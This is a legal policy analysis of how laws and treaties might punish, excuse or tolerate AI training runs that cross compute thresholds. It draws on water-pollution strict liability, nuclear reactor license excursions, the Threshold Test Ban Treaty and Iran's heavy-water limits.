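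Article II of the draft treaty directs governments to assume that any unauthorized AI development beyond the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and it provides no way to rebut this assumption. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer above the threshold can argue that the Act's presumption does not fit its model. The draft is stricter because Scher and colleagues fear that a training run could pass a point of no return that nobody foresaw, and an accidental run would be as dangerous in that respect as a deliberate one.

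The treaty addresses governments, however, and leaves them to punish companies. Each government promises to ban runs above the limits and "not permit" them within its jurisdiction. For a company in such a country, an unplanned crossing would be an offense in itself, unless national law added an excuse. The government, by contrast, could plausibly argue that it never permitted the run if it discovered an overrun at a private data center, halted it and reported it the same day. The draft does not settle whether that government would have kept its promise or only responded properly to a breach.

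## The case for making the crossing itself the violation

A country that joined a treaty like MIRI's would have to decide whether its own law excuses a company that passed the limit unintentionally. Under the simplest rule, anyone who trains past the threshold without permission breaks the law, whatever they intended, and the authority needs to establish only how many operations the run used. This rule makes sense only where the law bans training above the threshold or requires a license for it. Under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, a company may lawfully cross the threshold, so it can be punished only for neglecting a duty.

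### Why the developer's intent might not matter

A model trained with 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the same abilities whether its developer planned that total or reached it by accident. If a government set its limit because it considers larger models too dangerous to train unsupervised, that reason applies equally to a model that exceeds the limit by accident.

This shows that the danger doesn't depend on intent, but not that a small crossing is dangerous. Compute is only a proxy for risk, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold to trigger further scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A penalty for the crossing alone comes close to treating the threshold as an end in itself. But pollution limits are proxies too, and US law enforces them without waiting for actual harm. vLex's guide to damages, *Section 13 Penalties* (2012), cites *Chevron v. Yost* (1990),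 in which a federal appeals court upheld liability for an oil spill that caused no actual injury.

The developer also has more control than most polluters. It can halt a training run and keep everything up to the last checkpoint, while the operator of a sewage plant cannot stop the rain. In case C, where the chips did more work than planned, the run reached its planned 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 83 days. The developer could have stopped there with the model it had set out to train. Under a strict limit, it would have lost only the use of the chips it had booked for the last 17 days.

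A crossing is also easier to prove than a developer's expectations. The authority can show how much compute a run used from the numbers of parameters and tokens in the developer's records. Proving what the developer expected would require internal forecasts, messages and testimony. A company that knows the law excuses honest mistakes also has a strong reason to write a low forecast and keep it as evidence.

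Excusing honest errors also changes how an honest developer plans. Suppose forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, and the developer makes no corrections during the run. A run planned for exactly 10²⁶ FLOP then crosses the threshold half the time. One planned for 9.0 × 10²⁵ crosses about 13% of the time, and one planned for 8.3 × 10²⁵ about 2%. If the law excuses honest errors, the developer does best by planning right at the threshold, and half of its runs will cross despite an honest forecast. If every crossing costs money, the developer will leave a margin. In practice it can make adjustments during the run, so the margin can be much smaller than these figures suggest.

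### Strict liability in US water permits

The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids factories and sewage plants to discharge pollutants into US waters without a permit, which normally sets numerical limits. Section 1319 of the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title sets a civil penalty for violating a permit limit of up to $25,000 "per day for each violation". Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $37,500 by 2012 and have raised it further since. The civil provision does not mention intent, knowledge or care, and courts read it as imposing strict liability, which means that none of these has to be proved.

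*United States v. Tex-Tow* (1978), which vLex cites for the same principle, shows how strict this can be. A barge loading gasoline at another company's dock settled onto a hidden steel piling, which punctured the hull. The barge operator had not been careless, but the court held it liable for a civil penalty under the Act's separate provision on oil spills. It reasoned that a company whose business is moving oil can foresee that some will spill.

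The Act's crimes do require fault, and the penalties rise with it. These are the maximums for a first offense, before any inflation adjustment:

| What the government must prove about the violator's state of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day for each violation |
| Negligence | Fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, up to one year in prison, or both |
| Knowledge | Fine of $5,000 to $50,000 a day, up to three years in prison, or both |
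| Knowledge that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Fine of up to $250,000 ($1 million for an organization), up to 15 years in prison for individuals, or both |

The criminal provisions extend to "any responsible corporate officer", so managers can be prosecuted too. Falsifying records or tampering with a monitoring device is a separate crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

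In civil cases, fault still matters when a court sets the penalty. The U.S. Code directs the court to consider how serious the violation was, what the violator gained from it, its history of violations, its good-faith efforts to comply and the effect of the penalty on its business. A careful company that slightly exceeds a limit is therefore still in violation, but it may pay little. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also order any violator to comply, or ask a court for an injunction, without showing fault. For a training run, this power could matter more than the penalty, because the authority could order a halt without first investigating what the developer had known. A separate upset defense in the EPA's permit rules excuses some exceedances altogether.

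Strict liability needs an agreed measurement method. The Act lets the EPA prescribe the equipment, methods, places and intervals for sampling, and it requires operators to keep records, so the government can often prove a violation from the operator's own reports. A strict compute limit would need one official formula too. For Reflection AI's Beam, the two usual methods gave totals that differed by up to 64%, and the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of 30%. A government that enforced a strict limit with that much room for error would be punishing companies partly for their choice of method. Official rules that fixed the formula and what counts toward it would remove most of the problem.

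A company can also dispute the measurement. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004), a federal appeals court allowed a steelmaker to argue that its laboratory had overstated its zinc discharges. If the true discharge was within the limit, the company had not exceeded it, though the inaccurate report could be a separate violation. A developer should be able to make the same argument if its hardware counters included recomputation and so overstated the total by 30%.

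### When a compute crossing begins and ends

Because the Clean Water Act's penalties accrue by the day, companies and the government have fought over how to count days. A discharge above a daily limit counts as one day of violation. Some permits also limit the average over a month, and appeals courts in *Gwaltney of Smithfield* (1986) and *Tyson Foods* (1990) counted an excessive monthly average as a violation on every day of the month. At $25,000 a day, exceeding the average in a 30-day month carries a maximum penalty of $750,000, though the judge can impose less.

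A river recovers and the next day's discharge may be lawful, but a training total never falls. A law that punished compute crossings by the day would have to define when the violation ends. There are at least four possibilities:

- **The moment of crossing.** The violation is complete on the day the total passes 10²⁶, which is day 93 in case C. The developer then owes a single day's penalty and has no further financial reason to stop.
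- **Each day of training above the threshold.** Case C runs from day 93 to day 100, which makes eight days. In case A, the extended run, if the original 38 trillion tokens took 100 days, the run spends about nine days above the threshold.
- **Every day of the run.** A total, like a monthly average, is the product of all the days that went into it. By the reasoning in *Gwaltney*, case C would count as 100 days of violation.
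- **Each day the developer keeps the model.** The violation ends when the developer deletes everything after the last checkpoint below the threshold, or gets permission to keep it.

Water law has a close parallel to the last possibility in cases about material left in place. In *Sasser v. EPA* (1993), an appeals court treated unpermitted fill in a wetland as a violation on each day it remained there. The same year, another appeals court refused to treat lead shot left in the water at a gun club on Long Island Sound as a continuing violation. A finished model is more like the fill, since its owner can remove it and benefits from keeping it.

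Penalizing each day of training above the threshold has the clearest effect on behavior, because every further day adds to the penalty. But it favors developers with large clusters, since one with twice as many chips can do the same excess training in half the days and owe half as much. A penalty for each FLOP above the threshold would avoid this, and it would also be larger for a doubling than for an 8% overshoot.

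Penalties would have to be far higher than in water law. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 30,000 chips in case C cost $60,000 an hour. Even a penalty of $100,000 a day would total $800,000 over eight days, about what the chips cost in 13 hours. A company could treat that as a small added cost of crossing. US courts try to prevent this by calculating what the violator gained, according to vLex, which cites *Allegheny Ludlum*, but they can't exceed the daily maximum.

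### How the US nuclear regulator treats brief excursions

Reactor licenses are a closer parallel in one respect, because each states a single maximum heat output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses that number in the analyses that show a plant is safe, and an operator needs the agency's approval to raise it, as NRC's *Power Uprates* explains. Such a condition has no exception for honest mistakes. The license for the small research reactor at Reed College in Oregon, for example, authorizes steady operation at a power "not in excess of 250 kilowatts".

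In July 2008 the Reed reactor exceeded that limit in much the same way as the run in case C. NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 30, 2008* (2008) records that the staff were calibrating the instruments, which showed 230 kilowatts, with a new fuel element in place. After 70 minutes, a calculation based on the heat produced gave 281 kilowatts, 12% above the limit. The automatic shutdowns had the same error, so those set for 110% of licensed power would not have triggered until power reached 124%. The staff lowered the power, confirmed the error with another calibration, shut the reactor down and called the NRC.

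A developer could repeat that mistake by programming a run to halt at a certain compute total but calculating the running total from an assumed utilization. The halt would come late for the same reason the forecast was low. The staff at Reed caught the error because they had a second way of measuring. Developers have one too, since they can count tokens as well as chip time.

Similar events still happen. TRTR, an association of research reactors, lists a 2020 event at Purdue University in which a faulty calibration caused a reactor to run above its licensed power. In May 2025, a military research reactor briefly exceeded its limit because of an instrument malfunction.

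The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023) gives inspectors worked examples for commercial plants. In one, a reactor is running at 99.9% of licensed power when the operators prepare to switch feed pumps. The plant's procedure requires them to reduce power first, because the switch usually adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. They skip this step, and power rises to 100.2%. The NRC considers the lapse minor if the operators lower the power promptly once they notice and the reactor stays within its safety analysis. It is more than minor if they fail to notice or respond too slowly. The company must correct a minor violation, but the NRC takes no enforcement action.

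The NRC used to be stricter about the same event. In an earlier edition of these examples, it classed the skipped step as more than minor even though the operators corrected the power promptly. The event counted as minor only if they had reduced power beforehand and overshot anyway. The 2023 edition puts much more weight on how the operators respond and less on whether they could have prevented the excursion.

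In another example from the earlier edition, operators ran a reactor at 99.5% power for 90 minutes, then deliberately raised it to 101.4% for 30 minutes so that the two-hour average would be near 100%. The average was 99.98%, and the reactor stayed within the range that its safety analysis covered. The NRC still judged this more than minor, because the operators had exceeded the limit on purpose and had not promptly reduced power.

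Reactor practice supports part of the strict position. The license sets a fixed power limit, and the NRC decides afterward which violations deserve a response. The NRC can decline to act on brief excursions above the limit partly because an operator can undo them by lowering the power. An AI developer's only equivalent is to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

A limit on training compute is also simpler to define than a limit on reactor power. In 2007 the NRC replaced its 1980 guidance on what complying with a power limit meant. NRC's *Licensed Power Limit* (2007), a set of slides from a meeting that November, describes the uncertainty that followed. It lists many ordinary causes of power fluctuation, such as grid disturbances and changes in intake water temperature, and calls for definitions of steady operation and acceptable averaging. A compute limit needs no averaging rule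 because a running total of FLOP doesn't fluctuate.

### The three cases under a strict rule

Punishment is easiest to defend in Case A, because someone decided to extend the run and could have calculated that day that the new total was over the limit. Under a strict rule, no one has to argue about whether an extended run still counts as "unplanned". Under a law built like the Clean Water Act, the developer would owe a civil penalty regardless of what anyone knew. If the person who approved the extension knew the resulting total, the crossing would probably also be a knowing violation and therefore a crime.

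In case C the developer would also owe the civil penalty. Whether it had committed a crime would depend on what it did after the first week. If it measured 42% utilization, worked out the total and carried on, it crossed knowingly. If it never checked, a prosecutor could argue negligence. Staying ignorant on purpose would not be safe either. The Clean Water Act, for its most serious crime, lets prosecutors prove what a defendant knew with evidence that he took steps to shield himself from information.

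Case B, in which later training pushed the total over the threshold, is harder. The developer could have limited its reinforcement learning to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what it used, and a strict rule gives it a good reason to do so. But if it had used slightly less reinforcement learning, the run would have crossed only if the compute used to generate text for the model's own training counts. Punishing the developer for getting that question wrong would not make anyone more careful. A strict rule would be fair in that situation only if the authority had published detailed counting rules or would give a binding answer in advance.

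The argument from control is also weaker if a second company does the later training and doesn't know how much compute went into the original model. Holding the second company strictly liable is reasonable only if the law also requires the first company to disclose that amount.

### The objection that punishment requires fault

A criminal conviction is a public statement that someone did wrong, and it can put a person in prison. Many lawyers and philosophers consider it unjust to convict someone who took every reasonable precaution and had no idea a violation was taking place.

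US courts presume that Congress shares this view. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, believing that the military had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for converting government property because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. The statute did not mention criminal intent, but the Court held that it was still required. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man said he had not known his rifle could fire automatically. The Court required the government to prove that he knew, partly because the offense carried up to ten years in prison.

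The main exception is for public-welfare offenses, which involve dangerous goods and activities that people expect the government to regulate. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Court allowed the prosecution of people who had sold opium and coca products without the required forms, whether or not they knew that the drugs were covered. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), it upheld the misdemeanor conviction of a drug company's president after the firm shipped adulterated and misbranded medicine, although nobody had shown that he knew about it. The Court thought the risk should fall on a manager who could at least inform himself rather than on members of the public, who could not protect themselves.

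Training a frontier model is more like the drug business than like owning a rifle or collecting scrap. Few companies do it, they have lawyers, and they know that governments regard their largest runs as potentially dangerous. In *Morissette*, the Court observed that people accused of public-welfare offenses can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society may reasonably expect, and that is true of case C.

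The size of the punishment is a reason to require a guilty mind. Public-welfare offenses have traditionally carried small fines, which would not deter a company that spends $60,000 an hour on chips. A prison sentence long enough to deter its managers would bring the offense close to the one in *Staples*. The presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress could in most cases override it by writing plainly that none is necessary. That would settle the legal question, though critics could still object that the punishment is unjust.

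Supporters of strict liability can accept the objection and still keep most of their rule by following the Clean Water Act, which reserves prison for negligent or knowing violations. A civil penalty makes the company pay for a risk that it chose to run and could have reduced, without declaring anyone a criminal. This reply is persuasive as long as the penalty bears some relation to the excess compute and to what the developer gained from it. It is less persuasive if the penalty could bankrupt a careful company over a one-percent miscount, since calling it civil would make little difference to the people who lose their jobs. Large automatic penalties could also tempt a developer to conceal a crossing.

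## The case for excusing an unavoidable crossing

A law can treat every crossing as a violation but excuse a developer that proves it could not have prevented the crossing. This excuse is an affirmative defense, so the government must prove the violation before the developer has to prove the excuse. US water permits have included a defense of this kind for more than forty years, as an exception to the Clean Water Act's strict liability. A compute law would need one only if it made the crossing itself illegal, as the law of a country that joined MIRI's draft treaty might.

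### Limits that good equipment sometimes exceeds

US water law uses two kinds of discharge limit. Water-quality limits depend on how much pollution a river or bay can absorb, while technology-based limits depend on what good treatment equipment can achieve, whatever the effect on the water. In the 1970s the Clean Water Act required factories to match the "best practicable control technology currently available".

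Judge Sneed (1977), in *Marathon Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, described how the EPA turned that phrase into numbers for oil platforms in Cook Inlet, Alaska. For the salty water that comes up with the oil, the agency calculated how much measurements from platforms in the Gulf of Mexico varied. It then set a limit that a platform with the right equipment, run in exemplary fashion, would meet 99% of the time. For rain and wash water draining off the decks, the figure was 97.5%. With daily readings, a faultless platform would still exceed the deck drainage limit on about nine days a year. The EPA could have avoided this only by setting the limits so high that they controlled very little.

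Judge Brown (1981), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, listed equipment malfunctions, chemical reactions, and changes in the flow of water through the treatment system among the causes of these "upsets". The industry and the EPA agreed that upsets were inherent in the technology but disagreed about what the law should do when one happened.

### The dispute over prosecutorial discretion

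The EPA's first answer was to still count the violation but not prosecute a blameless operator. The oil companies wanted a written exception in their permits, and in *Marathon* the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the EPA to provide one. Sneed reasoned that the Act required the companies to use the best practicable technology, and that this technology could not keep them in compliance 100% of the time, as the permits required.

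Sneed did not think the EPA's restraint was an adequate substitute for a written exception. The agency might change its mind, and a court could not then dismiss the case on the ground that the violation was unavoidable. The Act also lets private citizens sue polluters, and they might sue where the EPA would not. The EPA complained that written exceptions would overload its staff. Sneed replied that the agency could make the operator produce the data and prove that the operator could not have prevented the upset.

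A year later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Weyerhaeuser v. Costle* (1978, reproduced on Justia). Paper mills had asked for a similar exception to limits that already allowed for more than 99% of the variation in performance. The court refused, partly because Congress wanted the limits to force improvements in technology. Without an excuse, a mill has to develop better monitoring, repairs and backup equipment.

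The court's other reason was that an exception would complicate enforcement. Without one, the judge only has to decide whether the plant discharged more than its limit. An exception would also require the judge to reconstruct what happened inside the plant and decide whether different equipment would have prevented the excess. The court feared that a simple proceeding would become "a form of inquest into the nature of system malfunction". A numerical exception, such as four excess discharges a year, would be simple to apply, but mills could use it to dump waste four times a year. The court also doubted that any rule could list every accident in advance, and it preferred to leave strikes, sabotage and drunken operators to the prosecutor's judgment.

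In *Corn Refiners Association, Inc. v. Costle* (1979), the Eighth Circuit sided with the D.C. Circuit. It conceded that the companies' argument had "substantial force", since the regulations seemed to require the impossible, but it gave more weight to pushing companies to develop better technology and keeping enforcement simple.

The EPA had by then proposed its own general upset provision, and the upset defense is now a standard condition of federal water permits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for permitting* allows states that run their own permit programs to leave it out.

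The technology-forcing argument is stronger for compute than for water pollution, because a running total and a programmed stop are much simpler to build than a better sewage plant. Endless inquests are less of a concern. In *NRDC v. EPA* (1988), also on Justia, the EPA counted about 60,000 outstanding water permits. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast for public models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 148 by the end of 2028, so an authority could investigate every disputed crossing.

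Discretion is also more awkward when there are only a few developers and the government knows them all. A decision not to prosecute one would look like favoritism even if it was right, and the authority could defend it more easily under a written test. Sneed's point about citizen suits applies only if the compute law lets private parties sue.

### What an operator must prove

The Code of Federal Regulations defines an upset as an exceptional incident that causes an unintentional and temporary violation of a technology-based limit, for reasons beyond the operator's reasonable control. The operator has the burden of proving the upset with signed logs made at the time or other relevant evidence.

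The operator must first identify the cause. It has no defense if it can show only that a reading was too high and that nobody knows why. The cause must also be outside the operator's reasonable control, which excludes operational error, poorly designed or inadequate treatment equipment, missed maintenance and carelessness. These exclusions cover much of what goes wrong in any plant, so the defense is much narrower than the word "upset" suggests.

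The operator must then show that it was running the plant properly at the time. Under a separate permit condition, proper operation includes adequate laboratory controls and quality assurance, so a plant that neglected its measurements will have trouble showing this even if its pumps and filters worked perfectly.

The operator must also have reported the upset within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within five days, giving the cause, the exact times, and the steps taken to stop the problem and prevent another. Finally, the operator must have taken all reasonable steps to minimize any illegal discharge that was likely to harm people or the environment.

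Another standard permit condition matters a great deal for training runs. Under it, an operator cannot defend a violation by arguing that it would have had to halt or reduce its activity to comply.

### Deliberate diversions and emergencies

Operators sometimes deliberately route waste around their treatment equipment, for example to repair it. The regulations call this a bypass and have a separate rule for it. A bypass is lawful if it is for essential maintenance and keeps discharges within the limits. Otherwise the operator must show that the bypass was necessary to prevent death, injury or severe property damage, that there was no feasible alternative, and that it gave notice. An operator that knows in advance it will need a bypass must give notice ten days before, if possible, and the permit authority can then approve it. An operator that could not foresee the bypass must report it within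 24 hours.

"Severe property damage" does not include money lost to delayed production. In *Marathon*, Sneed accepted that shutting in an oil well could qualify in some circumstances, because it can damage the reservoir and put some of the oil permanently out of reach. A developer that pauses a training run can resume it later, so its loss looks more like delayed production than a damaged reservoir.

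Air law has a similar defense for operating permits under Title V of the Clean Air Act, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls the emergency defense. The EPA removed it in 2023 and restored it in June 2026 after losing in court (EPA, *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule*, 2026). It requires a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable event that is beyond the operator's control and calls for immediate corrective action. Its other conditions closely follow those of the upset defense, including the exclusion of operator error and poor design.

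The emergency defense for air emissions requires notice within two working days of when the emissions exceeded the limit, while the water rule requires it within 24 hours of when the operator becomes aware of the problem. The air deadline is longer but can be much harsher, because an operator whose instruments failed may not discover the violation until the two days have passed.

### What kind of limit a compute threshold is

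Neither the upset defense nor the emergency defense covers limits based on health or water quality. If a regulator bases a limit on what equipment can achieve, it makes little sense to punish an operator when the equipment could not meet it. But when a limit reflects how much pollution a river can absorb, exceeding it does the same damage however careful the operator was.

In *NRDC v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit held that the Clean Water Act does not require an upset defense for water-quality limits. But it held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily when it dropped the defense for those limits, because the agency's only reason was that dischargers would rarely be able to use it. The court sent the question back to the EPA, and the current rule allows the defense only for technology-based limits. Under the court's reasoning, a legislature could excuse breaches of a harm-based limit but would not have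 to.

A compute threshold is closer to a water-quality limit. Governments chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP as rough markers of a model's capability. They did not measure how accurately developers hit a compute target and then set the threshold where careful developers would stay below it 99% of the time. A developer can always comply by planning a smaller run or stopping early, so Sneed's main argument, that the permits demanded more than the technology could deliver, doesn't apply to the amount of training.

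The compute threshold is also a much cruder marker of harm than a good water-quality limit. That is a reason to treat small crossings leniently whatever their cause, but not to excuse a crossing because a meter failed.

Sneed's argument is stronger when applied to measurement. If a strict law relied on estimates as rough as those the European Commission accepts, some careful developers would cross the threshold with no way of knowing, just as some faultless platforms exceeded their limits. An excuse for measurement failures could cover any error that remained after the authority fixed the counting method.

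### Applying the upset defense to the three cases

Suppose a compute law copied the upset defense but dropped the requirement of a technology-based limit. All three developers could identify the cause of their crossings and notify the authority within 24 hours, but they would have more trouble with the other elements.

| Element | Case A (extended run) | Case B (later training) | Case C (higher utilization) |
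|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | No | Only if the developer was wrong about the earlier total | Only until someone measured the utilization |
| Beyond reasonable control | No | Only if someone else supplied a wrong figure | No, the developer could have ended the run earlier |
| Proper operation | Possible | Depends on the records | Requires watching the count, which would have revealed the problem |
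| Remedial steps | Stop at the threshold | Stop at the threshold | Stop at the threshold |
| Temporary | Only if the developer gives up the excess training | Same | Same |

The last row is a problem for every compute crossing because a run's total training compute never falls. A crossing could count as temporary only if the developer deleted the checkpoints saved after the crossing or put them out of use until it had permission.

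The crossing in Case A does not qualify as unavoidable because someone decided to extend the run. The nearest equivalent in water law is a bypass, which is also deliberate, but a bypass is excused only if it was needed to prevent death, injury or severe property damage and there was no feasible alternative. The developer would meet neither condition, because the extension only produced a better model and the run could have ended at 38 trillion tokens. Water permits also require advance notice of any planned change that may lead to a violation. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to notify the authority before extending the run, and could ask for permission at the same time.

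The result in case B depends on the training records. If one company did all the training and kept proper records, it knew before reinforcement learning began that the planned amount would cross the threshold, so it chose to go ahead, as in case A. If the company had lost its records of the original pretraining, it did not cross on purpose, but it was not operating properly either. Water permits generally require operators to keep monitoring records for at least three years, and the stages in case B are only a few months apart.

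The defense could succeed if another company did the original pretraining. Suppose that company stated in writing that it had used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 8 × 10²⁵. The second company would expect its own 2.5 × 10²⁵ to bring the total to 9.7 × 10²⁵, but the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶. The crossing would have an identifiable cause, and the first company would be at fault. The second company would still have to show that it couldn't have caught the error. It could have caught it with one multiplication if the number of parameters and training tokens was public.

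Reinforcement learning also comes closest to the random variation of a treatment plant. Chen and colleagues reported utilization of 35% in one stage, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. Suppose the developer in case B had booked chips for a fixed time and expected to use 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 9.95 × 10²⁵. At the top of that utilization range, the same chip time would yield 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁶. No forecast could have ruled this out, but the developer could have stayed under the threshold without one by stopping when the compute count reached its limit.

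Case C looks most like an upset, because the developer could fairly argue that it did not control the run's efficiency. But it did control how long the run lasted. Either it was watching the compute count and crossed knowingly, or it wasn't watching and so was not operating properly. It also can't plead the cost of the chip time it would have wasted by stopping early, because water law expressly rejects that excuse.

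### A compute version of the defense

A legislature that wanted an excuse for unavoidable crossings could adapt the upset defense along these lines:

> A developer that crosses the threshold owes no penalty if it proves five things. First, an event it can identify caused the crossing, and reasonable care would not have prevented it. Second, before training began, the developer recorded an estimate below the threshold that included all earlier training of the model. Third, during the run, it updated its compute total every day by the official method, checked it by a second method, and set the run to stop below the threshold. Fourth, it stopped training as soon as it became aware of the crossing and notified the authority within 24 hours. Fifth, it secured every checkpoint from above the threshold and used none without the authority's permission. A decision to train for longer, higher utilization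 than expected, missing records and the cost of stopping do not qualify as causes. The authority may restrict the model even if the developer proves this defense.

Under the fourth condition, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the crossing, as in water law, because a developer with a faulty meter might not learn of it for weeks. Alone, this condition would reward a developer for not tracking its compute, so the third condition denies the defense to anyone who stopped counting. The fifth condition replaces the requirement that a violation be temporary.

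The final sentence makes the compute version weaker than the original upset defense, which defeats an enforcement action for the violation and not just the penalty. It makes sense to separate the two for a training run because the authority needs the same power over the model whether its developer was careful or reckless.

The authority should also have to decide quickly. Under the water rules, an operator can't ask a court to review the agency's view of an upset until someone brings an enforcement action. That wait is tolerable for a plant that has already resumed normal operation, but a developer that has locked away its newest model would lose money every week.

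A developer that meets the third condition will hardly ever cross the threshold, so few would need this defense. One could conclude, as the D.C. Circuit did, that prosecutors can handle such rare cases without a written rule. That conclusion is reasonable if the penalty is civil and a judge can reduce it for good faith, as under the Clean Water Act. The written defense matters more if the law imposes large automatic fines or criminal liability, because a judge might be unable to spare a developer that did everything right.

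### What could still qualify

A change in the counting rule is the clearest example. In one variant of case B, the run crosses the threshold only if the compute used to generate text for the model's own training counts. If the official method excludes that compute when the run begins, and the authority changes the method to include it before the run ends, the developer crosses the threshold without using more compute than it planned.

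A legislature could better handle a change in how compute is counted by applying the old method to runs that have already started. A developer that guesses wrong about an unclear rule has a weaker claim to be excused, since it could have asked the authority for a ruling. If it did ask, and relied on a written answer that the authority later withdrew, it should have the defense.

A crossing caused by faulty metering could also qualify as unavoidable, though more easily in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A developer that prepares its pretraining data in a fixed order can check the log against its position in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text during training, so the developer has no fixed sequence to check against. Suppose the developer in case B sets the run to stop when the log reaches 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, but a storage fault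 drops one record in eight. The true figure is 5.1 × 10²⁴, and the total ends 0.1% above the threshold.

Comparing the log with chip time might not expose a fault of that size. For Beam, Reflection AI's model, the two methods still differed by 9% after correcting for lost time, and the missing records here amount to about 14% of the logged reinforcement learning. Whether the developer has a defense would depend on the source of the fault. If its own engineers wrote the logging software and never tested it, the fault resembles the poorly designed equipment that water law excludes from the defense. The defense is meant for causes such as a hidden defect in a supplier's storage system that reasonable tests missed.

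Sabotage is a less convincing ground for an excuse. At the rate of case C, an intruder who restarted a run that had stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need more than four days on all 30,000 chips to reach the threshold. A developer that didn't notice for four days would struggle to prove that it was operating properly. The excuse is also less convincing when the developer's own automated software extended the run, because the developer chose the software and could have set a limit that the software couldn't change.

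## The case for tolerating a small unintended crossing

Under a tolerance margin, the law sets a band above the threshold, and a developer that ends up inside it by accident must talk to the authority but pays no penalty. The developer doesn't have to prove that it could not have prevented the crossing, as an affirmative defense would require even for a crossing of half a percent. Supporters argue that anyone aiming at a number will sometimes miss it slightly, and that treating every miss as a breach produces accusations over events that hardly matter. A margin applies only to a law that bans the crossing. Under a law like California's, which does not ban the crossing, a 5% margin would just raise the threshold by 5%.

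### Nuclear tests near 150 kilotons

The main precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, who was deputy to the chief US negotiator, recounts in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the American side expected a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons and that the delegations left the choice to the two leaders. Like 10²⁶ FLOP, 150 kilotons was a political choice on a continuous scale, and a test of 155 kilotons was not noticeably more dangerous than one of 150.

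Weapon designers could not promise to stay under the yield limit. A bomb's chain reaction multiplies within a fraction of a microsecond while the device blows itself apart, so a slight difference in how long the material holds together can change the yield considerably. Designers tested new weapons partly because they did not know exactly how the weapons would behave. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, yielded about 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction. Forecasts had improved by the 1970s, but a designer who aimed for 145 kilotons could still get 155.

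The two governments therefore agreed in advance that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though the understanding did not define "slight". Such a breach would still be a cause for concern and a subject for consultations. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a report on test safety, also attributes the allowance to the technical uncertainty in predicting yields. The US government put the understanding on the public record when it sent the treaty to the Senate.

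### Why the accusations came anyway

The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, although both countries agreed in 1976 to observe the limit in the meantime. For much of that time, American officials and newspaper columnists accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, often recorded thousands of kilometers away. Converting a tremor into kilotons requires assumptions about the rock at the test site, its water content and the path the waves took. The rock at the Soviet site was harder than in Nevada and absorbed less of the blast, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal. British seismologists corrected for this better and got lower yields. According to Ifft, the "yield wars" between the two groups lasted for years before the American side accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. Until then, government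 scientists could not refute the charges of cheating, because the same data supported estimates on either side of 150 kilotons.

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem. Each country was to give the other the true yields of some past tests, along with data on the local geology, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes the US government's refusal to ratify without better verification. That refusal delayed the exchange of data that would have reduced doubts about measurement.

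In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union finally each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The visiting team ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and timed the shock wave as it crushed the cable, which gave a much more direct reading of the yield. Ratification then went smoothly. Ifft wrote long afterward that he still did not know whether the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had.

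The allowance covered the tester's error in predicting a yield. It could not settle the dispute, which was over the other side's error in measuring that yield, because the estimates differed by much more than the few kilotons allowed.

The first kind of error, a bad forecast, is a much weaker excuse for a training run than for a nuclear test, because a developer can halt a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but nobody can halt an explosion at 149 kilotons. The second kind, measurement error, is almost the same problem for both. A government that had to judge a foreign run from satellite pictures and electricity use would be in much the same position as the American seismologists, and a small margin would help it very little. With the developer's logs, it could measure the run far better than either superpower could measure a distant test.

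### Iran's heavy water

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers, Iran could stock up to 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked the stock. Iran exceeded the limit twice in 2016, both times by less than 1%.

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records the first excess. On February 17, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes. They had sealed 20 tonnes for export a few days earlier, and that shipment had left the country by February 24. The agency did not call the excess a violation in the report.

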